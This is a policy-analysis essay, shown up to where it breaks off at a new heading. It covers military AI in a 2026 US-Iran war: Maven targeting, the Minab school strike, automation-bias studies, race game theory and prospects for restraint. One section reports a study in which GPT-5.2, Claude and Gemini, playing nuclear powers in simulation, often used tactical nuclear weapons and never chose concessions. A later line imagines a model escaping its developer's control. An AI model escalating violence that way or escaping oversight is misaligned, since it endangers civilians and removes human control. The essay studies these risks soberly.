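In its war with Iran, the United States extensively used the Maven Smart System, which proposes targets from images, sensor data and existing intelligence records for commanders to decide on. Kahn and colleagues cite a report that Maven brought information to senior commanders in minutes rather than hours or days. Hiebert, in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, cites press reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was used within Maven to help with intelligence assessments, strike planning and simulating battlefield situations. According to Amnesty International USA, Anthropic's chief executive said that he did not know whether or how the military had used the company's software to select targets.

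There is no first-hand source for the claim, made in many accounts of the war, that AI produced 1,000 targets on the first day. The number comes from General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, who told reporters on 2 March 2026 that US forces had struck "more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours". His prepared remarks, in the Department of War transcript *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*, do not mention AI. He credited months and in some cases years of planning against "this particular target set", and said that strikes had hit hundreds of pre-planned targets. SOFREP's *Pentagon Bets $15B on Artificial Intelligence to Outthink Adversaries* reports that Maven "identified and processed" 1,000 targets that day, but cites no source.

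It is also slightly unclear whose strikes the figure covers. NTD's *US Strikes More Than 1,000 Targets in Iran on First Day* (2026) cites Central Command for a total that includes Israeli strikes, while Caine described Israel's strikes as separate and additional. A "target" may also be much smaller than readers might expect. Gulf News' *Day-and-night strikes hit 2,000 targets in Iran to crush IRGC* explains that the count includes individual missile batteries, radars and launchers, so one base could account for a dozen targets.

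An opening attack of this size does not require modern AI. On one day in March 2003, the US-led coalition launched about 1,700 sorties against Iraq, including some 500 cruise missiles. AI may have reduced the number of people needed. Kahn and colleagues cite a finding that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven with 20 people, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 war that had relied on more than 2,000. That would be a large reduction in staff if it holds in combat, but the comparison predates the Iran war and is little evidence of how well the smaller team would catch mistakes under pressure.

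### How much time reviewers had

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. The number of teams is not public, but if twenty worked in parallel around the clock, each would have about 29 minutes per target. The pace then dropped quickly. WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours* reports a Central Command (CENTCOM) total that leaves about 250 for the second day, if it covers the same forces as the first-day count. Völkerrechtsblog, a site on international law, gives nearly 2,000 for the first four days, and CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) gives more than 11,000 by 28 March.

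| Period | Targets struck | One target every | Time per target with 20 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 86 seconds | 29 minutes |
| First 48 hours | 1,250 | 138 seconds | 46 minutes |
| First 4 days | 2,000 | 173 seconds | 58 minutes |
| First 29 days | 11,000 | 228 seconds | 76 minutes |

These averages do not show that anyone rushed. They leave out the work done before the war, which could be far more than was done on the day. If the same twenty teams had spent 60 eight-hour days preparing the first thousand targets, each target would have had almost ten hours. The averages also treat all targets alike, although a mobile launcher that appears without warning may get a few minutes and a headquarters may get several meetings. And they count one review per target, when analysts, lawyers, weapons planners and commanders may each examine it separately.

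A target prepared early can change after approval. If a building has a new use, a five-minute look at a recent photograph is more useful than a ten-hour review from 2025. The time available on the day of the attack therefore matters most for a final check that the old information is still true.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, at least two strikes hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, during lessons. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) gives a death toll of at least 156, including 120 children and 26 teachers, based on reporting by Drop Site News. An Associated Press investigation, described in Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*, put the number of schoolchildren killed at more than 100, and other counts put total deaths at about 175–180.

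President Trump at one point blamed Iran, without offering evidence. A preliminary Pentagon investigation found that the United States was responsible, which NPR later confirmed. Press TV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) reports that US officials knew this within hours. Press TV is owned by the Iranian state, so its claim about the timing needs better support, but the finding of US responsibility does not depend on it.

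The most likely cause of the Minab school strike is an old intelligence record. In March, sources for both Reuters (2026) and the Washington Post (carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) pointed to outdated data or an intelligence error. The New York Times gave the most specific account, relayed by Futurism, in which officers at Central Command created the coordinates from outdated data that the Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied. Three sources later told CNN that officials had bypassed repeated warnings to check old intelligence again, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). These accounts are consistent, but they all rely on unnamed sources and may share some of them.

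AI's role in the strike is much less clear. Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" in the campaign and that humans approved the strike. His statement does not show that any of those tools were involved in the strike on the school. The New York Times reported that investigators were asking whether AI models or data-processing programs were to blame, and that officials called the strike "human error" regardless of the answer. According to Völkerrechtsblog, the internal findings were that the technology did not cause the mistake.

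A later article, Al-Ahed News' *Pentagon Report on Deadly Minab School Strike Delayed*, suggests otherwise. Citing Bloomberg, it says the completed report reportedly criticises "excessive reliance on automated targeting systems", along with poor intelligence and cuts to the teams that monitor civilian protection. Al-Ahed is linked to Hezbollah and was paraphrasing another outlet, so this is weak evidence for the exact wording, but the account could still be accurate. Someone may have left the old record in the database, and other people may then have trusted a system that presented it as current.

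The question "did AI cause it?" covers at least four possibilities:

- A recognition model looked at the school and mistook it for a military building. None of the reported findings support this.
- Software passed on the old record without showing how old it was.
- The speed of the campaign, which AI helped to make possible, left people less time or inclination to check.
- AI could have compared the record with recent images and flagged the school, but nobody used it for that.

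Intelligence agencies made this kind of mistake long before Maven. In 1999 American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, partly because US databases still listed it at an old address. Minab is therefore poor evidence that AI introduced a new kind of error, though it does suggest that faster targeting does not fix this old one and may spread it if nobody checks the data first.

Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. The law of armed conflict places that duty on the attacker whatever software was involved, so officials who call the strike "human error" have not answered the legal question. They have not published the evidence either. According to Egypt Independent, members of Congress say that an independent general submitted a first version of the report in April and that Central Command then held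 on to it. By early October the Pentagon had announced no findings or compensation, and officials reportedly planned to wait until after the November elections.

### Whether people check a machine's advice

Human approval protects civilians only if the person approving is willing to disagree with the software. Psychologists call excessive trust in a machine's advice automation bias, and unjustified distrust algorithm aversion. As an example of automation bias in war, Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, cite two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot air-defence batteries contributed to three deaths among friendly forces, partly through errors in their automated identification systems. Kahn and colleagues give an example of algorithm aversion from 1988. By their account, the combat system of the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian,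 but the crew rejected the identification and shot the airliner down.

Horowitz and Kahn tested how ordinary people respond to such advice. They recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, and asked them to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, each person had 7 or 10 seconds to judge each of ten aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as well tested or still in training.

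People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to switch after AI advice. Their predicted rate was 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for those with the least background and 16 per cent for those with the most. The researchers suggest that people who know a little about AI are overconfident in it, and that those who know more have learned its limits. People who got every practice round right also switched less often (18 per cent of the time) than those who got none right (more than 25 per cent). Some of the advice was correct, so switching was not always a mistake.

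Soldiers may behave differently from civilians, so Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier study who were of similar age and had been to university. The cadets changed their answers about half as often. They also paid more attention to how well the AI adviser had been tested, switching in 8.5 per cent of cases when it was well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was not. Testing made almost no difference to how often the civilians switched. In the easier rounds, where they could have checked for themselves, the civilians followed wrong AI advice in 9 per cent of trials.

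Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the difference, though they accept that they cannot prove it. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at the task. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 per cent for the civilians, and the first study had found that skilled people switch less. The cadets had also volunteered, and AI advanced rapidly in the three years between the two surveys.

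Both experiments tested single quick judgements, so they are weaker evidence about how a real targeting cell works. Nobody died if a participant was wrong, and no participant had spent months using the same system. Long use could make real operators more trusting, since Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people made more errors of this kind when a machine was consistently accurate. But real staff work in teams and can ask for another image. The experiments are a good reason to train operators and show them test results, but they do not measure how often officers in Iran or Gaza approved a bad target.

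### Frontier models in simulated nuclear crises

A general-purpose model may also advise commanders on what to do next, which is a different risk from misidentifying a building. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Their 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a choice with a more violent one and informed only the side whose choice it had replaced.

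Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. Both sides made nuclear threats or preparations in 95 per cent of the study's games. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when simulated accidents escalated its already extreme choices. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

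GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with deadlines. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline, and its win rate rose from zero to 75 per cent. A model tested in calm conditions may therefore behave differently in a crisis. However, only particular scenarios had deadlines, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effects of other features of those scenarios. Each model also had only 14 places across the 21 games, counting both sides when it played itself, so one different result would change its overall figure by about seven percentage points.

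The simulation differed greatly from real command. The models had sole authority, with no advisers, allies or voters, and the game rewarded gaining territory. Payne did not run the same games with people, so the results do not show that a human leader would have been more careful. Newer models have since surpassed all three and may behave differently. No government is known to let a language model decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

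The results apply better to staff work, such as gaming out battlefield situations, which Claude reportedly did for the Iran campaign. A planner who asks a model for options could get a list that leaves out concessions, and might not notice the omission. Models are therefore worth testing for the range of options they offer, both with and without time pressure.

### What speed is worth, and what remains secret

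The value of speed depends heavily on the target. A missile launcher can move within minutes, so identifying it faster may save the people it would have fired at. A building will normally still be there the next day, so requiring a fresh check of every fixed target before an attack would usually do little military harm, except when surprise matters, as it did on the first morning in Iran. Militaries have a good case for urgency in guiding drones and striking moving targets, but a much weaker case for skipping checks on buildings.

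Accuracy is harder to judge. Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent. The software has probably improved since, and an analyst using it may do better than either alone. But recognising objects is only part of the job, because a system could identify a building correctly without detecting that it had become a school.

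Human control is the hardest to assess from outside. In the cases described here, armies generally maintain that a person chooses or approves the target, and there is no good public evidence that Israel or the United States let these systems launch attacks by themselves. But the public cannot see how carefully reviewers check targets before approving them. Rejection rates would help show this, since a reviewer who rejects one proposal in five is probably checking them, and one who never rejects any may be approving them as a formality. Neither country has published its rejection rates, the time its reviewers spend, or how often later checks find that a target was wrong. Some secrecy is reasonable because an enemy could exploit details of how the systems find targets, but overall rejection and error rates would reveal much less.

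## How military urgency works against restraint

War can make a government less willing to limit AI. The government hopes to gain more by ignoring a limit, and fears losing more if only its rival ignores it. Officials come to see caution as the greater danger, companies and commands come to depend on the work continuing, and secrecy leaves each side guessing what the other has built. The pessimistic case links these steps together, but some are much better supported than others, and most apply more to limits on using AI than to limits on developing it.

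### The prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two rival states have promised not to field weapons that choose their own targets. They face a prisoner's dilemma if each would most like to arm while the other keeps the promise, would least like to keep it while the other arms, and prefers mutual restraint to mutual arming. Whatever the other does, each then does better by arming, so in a single round both arm and end up worse off than if both had kept the promise.

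Rivals usually deal with each other for years, so a state that cheats can expect retaliation. To model this, let T be what a state gets when it alone breaks the limit, R what each gets when both keep it, and P what each gets when both break it. In the model, each state keeps the limit until the other breaks it, and then never keeps it again. Each values a gain in the next round at δ times the same gain now, where δ is between 0 and 1.

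A state that always keeps the limit gets R in every round, which is worth R/(1−δ) in total. A state that breaks it gets T once and P in every later round, worth T + δP/(1−δ). Keeping the limit is at least as good when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 0.5. If war raises T to 8, because a better weapon wins battles, the threshold rises to 5/7, or about 0.71. Two states with a δ of 0.6 could therefore sustain the limit in peacetime but not in war.

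This assumes that each state notices a breach at once. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) stresses that cooperation also depends on whether each side can tell if the other is cooperating. If a breach stays hidden for one extra round, the cheating state collects T twice before the punishment starts, and the threshold becomes the square root of the earlier figure.

| Situation | T | Threshold if a breach shows at once | Threshold if it stays hidden for one extra round |
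|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | 5 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| War | 8 | 0.71 | 0.85 |

In this example, hiding a breach for one round does as much damage as the war. War may also lower δ, because a government that could be defeated this winter has little reason to think about the balance of arms in 2035.

The payoffs are invented, so only the direction of the change is meaningful, and even that is not certain, because war can also make mutual arming worse for both sides, which lowers P. With these numbers, the threshold rises only if T increases by more than P falls.

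The effect of war also depends on what the states are limiting. A drone that resists jamming can help an army within weeks, so war clearly increases the temptation to break a limit on such weapons. A new frontier model takes months to train and longer to reach a military unit. Anyone who thinks a lead in frontier models would decide the balance of power will see a very strong temptation to break a limit on them even in peacetime, and war adds little to it.

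### When reassurance would be enough

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, compared the prisoner's dilemma with a more hopeful game, the stag hunt. Several hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to chase a rabbit. Each prefers a share of the stag to a rabbit, so a hunter leaves only if he fears that another will. States are in the same position if each prefers mutual restraint even to being the only one armed. Assurance that the other will hold back is then enough to keep each restrained, without threats.

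War can still undermine cooperation in a stag hunt. Suppose a state values mutual restraint at 4, arming alone at 3, mutual arming at 2 and restraint alone at 1. It should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 50 per cent chance that its rival will too. If war lowers the value of restraint alone to −2, the state needs to be at least 80 per cent sure. Jervis makes the same point about a hunter who will starve unless he eats that day. The hunter may take the rabbit even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions, and he is more likely to do so if he knows that they are starving too. A public declaration of AI mobilisation may have a similar effect on rivals, because they can infer from it how desperate the declaring state believes its situation to be.

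Officials can also miss the possibility of mutual restraint. A 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway towards the border between Persia and Afghanistan compared the results if Britain built one, if Russia did and if both did, and favoured building. Jervis points out that it never mentioned the option of neither side building. Hegseth leaves out much the same option when he claims that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". He compares American speed with American slowness, but doesn't consider an agreement under which China would slow down as well.

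Whether AI is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt is disputed. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) acknowledge that supporters of racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, see a prisoner's dilemma. They reject that ranking of the outcomes, arguing that racing is not in a state's own interest because it makes a catastrophe more likely, brings less advantage than its supporters expect and encourages the rival to race.

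This argument is reasonable for limits on AI development if the risk of catastrophe is as high as its proponents think. It does not apply to a guided drone, which could fail badly without threatening the country that built it. Limits on useful battlefield weapons therefore look more like a prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance alone is unlikely to preserve those limits in a war.

### The security dilemma

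Two states can end up in a conflict that neither wants, because many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make others less safe. This is the security dilemma. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same ships could block Germany's trade and cut it off from its colonies. Jervis thinks the dilemma is worst when leaders don't notice it. In 1949 Dean Acheson, the US secretary of state, told senators that no country had reason to fear the NATO treaty unless it was planning aggression. A government that reasons this way will take a rival's alarm as proof of bad intentions.

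In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security applies the dilemma to the speed of war. If one side lets machines make decisions faster than people can, the other may feel it must do the same, even if the machines decide badly. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, asked in 2016 how the United States would respond in that position. Both sides could be left with less control over their own forces and no lasting advantage. High-speed trading has caused sudden stock market crashes in a similar way, but regulators can halt trading automatically, and nobody has that authority over states.

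The Pentagon's April 2026 targeting doctrine shows some sign of this reasoning, as it links greater autonomy to the speed of future wars. Ukraine fits less well, because drone makers there added terminal guidance mainly to cope with jamming that cut the link to the pilot, not to match faster decisions by Russian machines. Still, drones led to jamming, which led to more autonomous drones, and neither side could easily have stopped first.

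The security dilemma is a poor guide to dealing with a state that wants to attack, so Ukraine would gain nothing by assuming that Russia was only acting out of fear. Jervis notes that British leaders in the 1930s were so alert to the dilemma that they treated Hitler as an insecure leader with limited grievances. Scharre also accepts that making a rival less secure can be useful if it deters an attack.

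### How much safety a race costs

The games above treat restraint as all or nothing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety a developer would give up to finish first. In it, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so any increase in safety lowers a team's score by the same amount. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

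A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the others. A team with an e of 0 does not care who wins, while one with an e of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth se to the team, because s is the chance that the AI works and e is what the team loses if a rival succeeds instead. The cut therefore raises the team's expected payoff by εse/μ. But in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The two effects balance when s = μ/(ne). Since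 s cannot exceed 1, equilibrium safety is the smaller of 1 and μ/(ne).

With two teams and μ = 1, raising e from 0.5 to 1 cuts safety from 1 to 0.5, so the risk of disaster rises from 0 to 50 per cent. This example makes the pessimistic case look slightly stronger than it is, because the risk begins only when e passes 0.5, and raising e from 0.2 to 0.5 would leave it at 0.

The results change if the teams know more. The figures below come from the paper's formulas, again with two teams and μ = 1.

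| What the teams know | Risk of disaster at e = 0.5 | Risk of disaster at e = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own | 56% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk. When all capabilities are public, a team with a small lead also cuts safety, because the team behind could otherwise overtake it by taking more risk. Ignorance of capabilities is therefore safest in this model, though Armstrong and colleagues add in a footnote that secrecy can damage the trust needed for an agreement.

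The risk also depends heavily on the number of teams and on how much skill matters. If nobody's capability is known and e = 1, five teams would produce a risk of 80 per cent. In the model, a government that merged its country's laboratories in wartime could therefore lower the risk while raising enmity towards foreigners. If skill mattered twice as much relative to risk-taking (μ = 2 instead of 1), two teams at full enmity would choose complete safety.

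These results depend on strong assumptions. The teams choose once, feel the same enmity towards one another, and cannot negotiate or inspect one another's work. Only the first AI matters, and a disaster is equally bad for everyone. The assumption that safety always slows a team down is perhaps the most doubtful, because an unreliable model is also a worse product and a worse weapon.

It is also unclear how much a particular war raises e, the hostility between teams, among the leading AI developers. The war with Iran did not pit the United States against a country with a leading AI laboratory. Hostility between Washington and Beijing could raise e between American and Chinese developers, but it gives OpenAI no new reason to fear Google. The model supports the claim that hostility can reduce safety, but it doesn't show how much mobilisation has done so.

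Later work complicates the result about ignorance. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms repeatedly choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. The firms can race endlessly if the risk is low but not if it is high, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. The finding on hidden capabilities is closer to the calculation about hidden breaches than to Armstrong and colleagues' result. Ignorance can weaken the temptation in a single race, but restraint over many rounds requires each side to see what the other is doing.

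*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also provides some evidence from human participants. They responded to their opponent's earlier choices, and those who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. Their attitudes to risk alone did not explain this. A laboratory game has small stakes and does not involve military commanders or regulators, but if the pattern holds more widely, official warnings about falling behind could make developers less careful.

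### Delay, contracts and commands

Orders to treat delay as a risk put officials under the same pressure. These orders are sensible when slow approval leads to deaths at the front. They are also dangerous, because officials can see a missed deadline immediately but may not see the harm from a skipped test for years.

Scharre gives an example from before the current AI boom, the V-22 Osprey, a tilting-rotor aircraft that crashed four times during development and killed 30 American service members. Under schedule pressure, the programme had carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of one dangerous airflow effect, which later caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people. A slow bureaucracy does not guarantee careful testing either. The F-35 programme took 25 years to get the fighter to an operational unit, yet put it into production before its first test flight.

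Both programmes cut corners to meet funding and production deadlines, without any declaration of mobilisation. This makes it harder to blame mobilisation for weak testing, but it also suggests that even ordinary schedule pressure can be dangerous, and wartime orders add to that pressure.

The V-22 also shows how hard it can be to stop a programme, because the Pentagon continued with it after all four crashes. An Autonomous Warfare Command would have a budget, a headquarters and officers whose careers depended on robotics. Contractors would have factories and staff to keep busy. Jervis argued that cooperation becomes especially hard when a military-industrial complex makes arms desirable for their own sake. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a "burgeoning coalition" of weapons makers, defence contractors and AI companies.

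Such interests do not always win. The Army cancelled Future Combat Systems, a family of networked vehicles and drones, in 2009 after spending close to $20 billion. The new command is not yet established in law. Limits on autonomous weapons would be easier to agree before money and careers depend on those weapons, so the timing of mobilisation is a good reason for concern.

The same momentum is probably weaker for frontier developers, because they also sell to the public and so depend less on the Pentagon than a shipyard that builds only warships depends on the navy. They are more interested in avoiding regulation, and talk of a race has been useful to them for that purpose. In 2024 opponents of SB 1047, a Californian bill to require safety tests for the most powerful models, claimed it would let China take the lead. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that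 Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, paid for the website that carried this message. The governor vetoed the bill, but his veto message mainly criticised its focus on the largest models, so the argument about China may not have been decisive.

National politicians have made a similar argument. According to Lawfare, Vice President Vance warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI, and Senator Ted Cruz opposed burdens on developers, arguing that they were a way to lose the race. The urgency in both arguments came from rivalry with China rather than from a war.

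### How secrecy makes rivals look worse

A state that cannot see what its rival is building has to estimate. Planners have reason to guess high, because they will take more blame for missing a threat than for exaggerating one. In the late 1950s many Americans believed in a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of intercontinental missiles, far fewer than the United States. By then the fear had helped to justify a large American build-up.

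Something similar can happen with AI. Transformer cites a New Yorker report that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Such claims are effective because, like this one, they are hard for outsiders to disprove at the time.

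The model by Armstrong and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much the risk of disaster rises when a leader underestimates its lead. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.4 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.4 and runs a 60 per cent risk of disaster. If it wrongly believes its lead is only 0.1, it accepts a 90 per cent risk. This example goes slightly beyond the model, which assumes that the public information is correct.

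*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing also encourages secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder. Secrecy and fear could reinforce each other, and secrecy also makes inspection harder. But secrecy does not always lead states to overestimate a rival. Western intelligence agencies underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991 and overestimated its weapons in 2002. Overestimation is plausible where officials already expect the worst, as many in Washington do about China.

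### Is it an arms race?

Scharre argued in 2021 that the rivalry in military AI was not an arms race by the usual academic standard. Under that standard, which he took from the political scientist Michael Wallace, two or more comparable rivals must increase their military spending abnormally fast because of pressure from each other. Military spending normally grows by about 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, but in an arms race the rate exceeds 10 per cent and may reach 20 to 25. Bloomberg Government had estimated that the US military spent $5 billion on AI research in fiscal year 2020. That was about 0.7 per cent of the Pentagon's budget, far too little to make total spending grow that fast. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at roughly 1 per cent and preferred to call the rivalry an "adoption competition".

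His figures are now old. President Trump's defence request for fiscal year 2027 is about 50 per cent larger than the one for 2026, so American growth would easily pass Wallace's threshold if Congress approved it. China's official increases of 7.2 per cent a year are above normal but below 10 per cent. Since Wallace requires abnormal growth on both sides, the public figures still do not show an arms race. They would show a sharp acceleration in American spending alone, partly for reasons that have little to do with AI or China. Hidden Chinese spending could change that conclusion.

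Scharre is right that "arms race" is the wrong term, but most of the pessimistic case does not depend on it. He himself warned that, even without an arms race in Wallace's sense, belief in a race could lead armed forces to skimp on testing, and wars could become harder to control. He advised governments not to use the phrase because rivals might act on it.

### The race that China may not be running

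Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and the researcher Kristy Loke raised a more damaging objection in a 2025 essay for The Wire China. They argued that China did not appear to be racing towards AGI. Its leaders had not made AGI a national priority, and there was no sign of a state project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Chinese policy focused on spreading AI through the economy. They wrote that American companies were racing one another to AGI and using China to justify it.

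If this is right, limits on development pose much less of a prisoner's dilemma. The United States would be refusing to slow down for fear of a rival that was not pursuing the same goal. Transformer adds that China's AI+ Initiative, its main plan for using AI across the economy, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. The article draws on a paper its writer co-wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, so it is not independent support for his view.

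This objection calls for caution because Chinese policy can change faster than outside analysts notice. The five-year plan released in March 2026 mentions, in guarded terms, exploring paths to general AI, and the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba have spoken of pursuing AGI. A country could also compete hard in military AI without racing towards AGI, and China has explicit goals for "intelligentised" warfare. The objection is therefore much stronger against claims about frontier models than against claims about drones and targeting.

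Ó hÉigeartaigh and Stephen Cave argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that the rhetoric of a race can do harm even without an actual race, by encouraging people to cut corners on safety and making conflict more likely. Samm Sacks, a China specialist, told Transformer about a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, shortly after the White House published its AI Action Plan, which begins by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant complained that this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safeguards. That is only one remark, but it describes how American urgency could weaken restraint in China.

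### Does military adoption speed up frontier models?

An army can buy a lot of AI without funding a more capable model. Neither terminal guidance for drones nor the office tools on GenAI.mil required a new frontier model. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* observes that profit drives innovation in AI and that the leading companies are not building weapons. If so, military adoption could grow quickly with almost no effect on the pace of frontier development.

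The spending figures largely support this. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, much of it for AI data centres, according to a Financial Times count.

| Military money | Amount | Share of the four companies' planned spending |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon AI request, 2024 | $1.8 billion | 0.2% |
| Ceilings of the 2025 contracts with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI | $0.8 billion | 0.1% |
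| Autonomy request, fiscal year 2026 | $13.4 billion | 1.8% |
| Autonomous warfare request, fiscal year 2027 | $54 billion | 7.4% |

The figure for the 2024 request comes from Transformer, which puts the 2021 equivalent at roughly $0.8 billion. The years and definitions differ, so the shares are only rough guides. Most of the money in the two largest rows would buy hardware, so the contracts with developers are the closest match, and they are tiny next to the $13 billion that Microsoft alone has put into OpenAI. The Pentagon had far more influence over computer chips in the early 1960s, when missile and space programmes bought most of the integrated circuits that American companies made.

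The table leaves out secret spending, but even several billion dollars more would not change the comparison much. Small sums can still matter when, for example, a developer needs a customer for a new data centre. But investors have not waited for Pentagon spending before funding AI.

Military urgency also affects AI development in ways other than spending. The Wire China points out that AI companies have cited the race with China when asking for more energy projects, access to copyrighted material and an end to state regulation. NSPM-11's push for rapid adoption also makes AI developers more valuable to the government, which may be reluctant to order a company to slow down if it sees that company as part of the national defence. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic suggests that this protection depends on the company's cooperation.

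The claim that military adoption of AI need not speed up frontier development is right about money, since buying a million more drones would probably do almost nothing for the next frontier model. It is less convincing about politics. If military rivalry led the government to refuse to require safety tests, that model could arrive sooner even with no extra Pentagon spending.

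## How military urgency can work for restraint

Military urgency could also lead states to restrain AI in four ways. A frightening accident could show leaders a danger they share. Commanders could refuse tools they cannot rely on. Governments could take over the most capable models, so fewer parties would have to agree on limits. Or each state could hold back because it expected its rivals to sabotage any attempt at dominance. These arguments rest on different assumptions, so one can fail without affecting the others.

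### Fear after a close call

A close call can make leaders accept limits that they would have rejected a month earlier. The usual example is the Cuban missile crisis. Within a year of it, the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a hotline and agreed to a partial ban on nuclear tests. For a close call involving AI to have the same effect, leaders would have to learn of it, blame the technology instead of their rival, and know of a limit that could prevent a repeat.

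Some officials may need a shock such as an accident, which could settle some of their doubts about AI faster than another report. One national security expert told Pruet and colleagues, "We don't have an information gap, we have a visceral belief gap." Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran Project Maven in its early years, described decision-makers as torn between claims that AI will end the human race and claims that it can't add four-digit numbers.

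Frightened governments tend to take easy measures first. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, states adopted a convention on early notice of nuclear accidents within five months, but the convention did not restrict reactors. The AI-incident channel that Washington announced after talks with Beijing in September 2026 is similarly modest. Peter Quaranto, writing for Notre Dame's Kroc Institute, thinks such measures are a reasonable place to start. He argues that powerful countries that reject a treaty on autonomous weapons can still see a shared interest in avoiding unintended escalation, and could begin with voluntary safeguards.

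The main objection is that frightened governments often arm themselves instead. *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) lists shocks that overturned presidents' plans. George W. Bush meant to reduce American commitments abroad until the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended Joe Biden's hopes of a "stable and predictable" relationship with Moscow. Both shocks were deliberate attacks, whereas Chernobyl was an accident. With AI it may be hard to tell an attack from an accident. If a command system failed during a crisis, each side might suspect that the other had hacked it.

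The strike on the school in Minab is a discouraging but partial test of this argument. More than seven months later, the Pentagon had not announced any findings. But the strike didn't endanger American leaders or their population, so those leaders had little reason to feel the kind of fear this argument depends on.

Fear of AI could support limits on its military use or on its development, depending on what went wrong. A disastrous strike would strengthen the case for stricter approval of targets, while a model that escaped its developer's control would strengthen the case for conditions on training. If an AI accident frightened both Washington and Beijing and each responded only by spending more and testing less, that would be strong evidence against the argument that military urgency can work for restraint.

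### Commanders who want reliable tools

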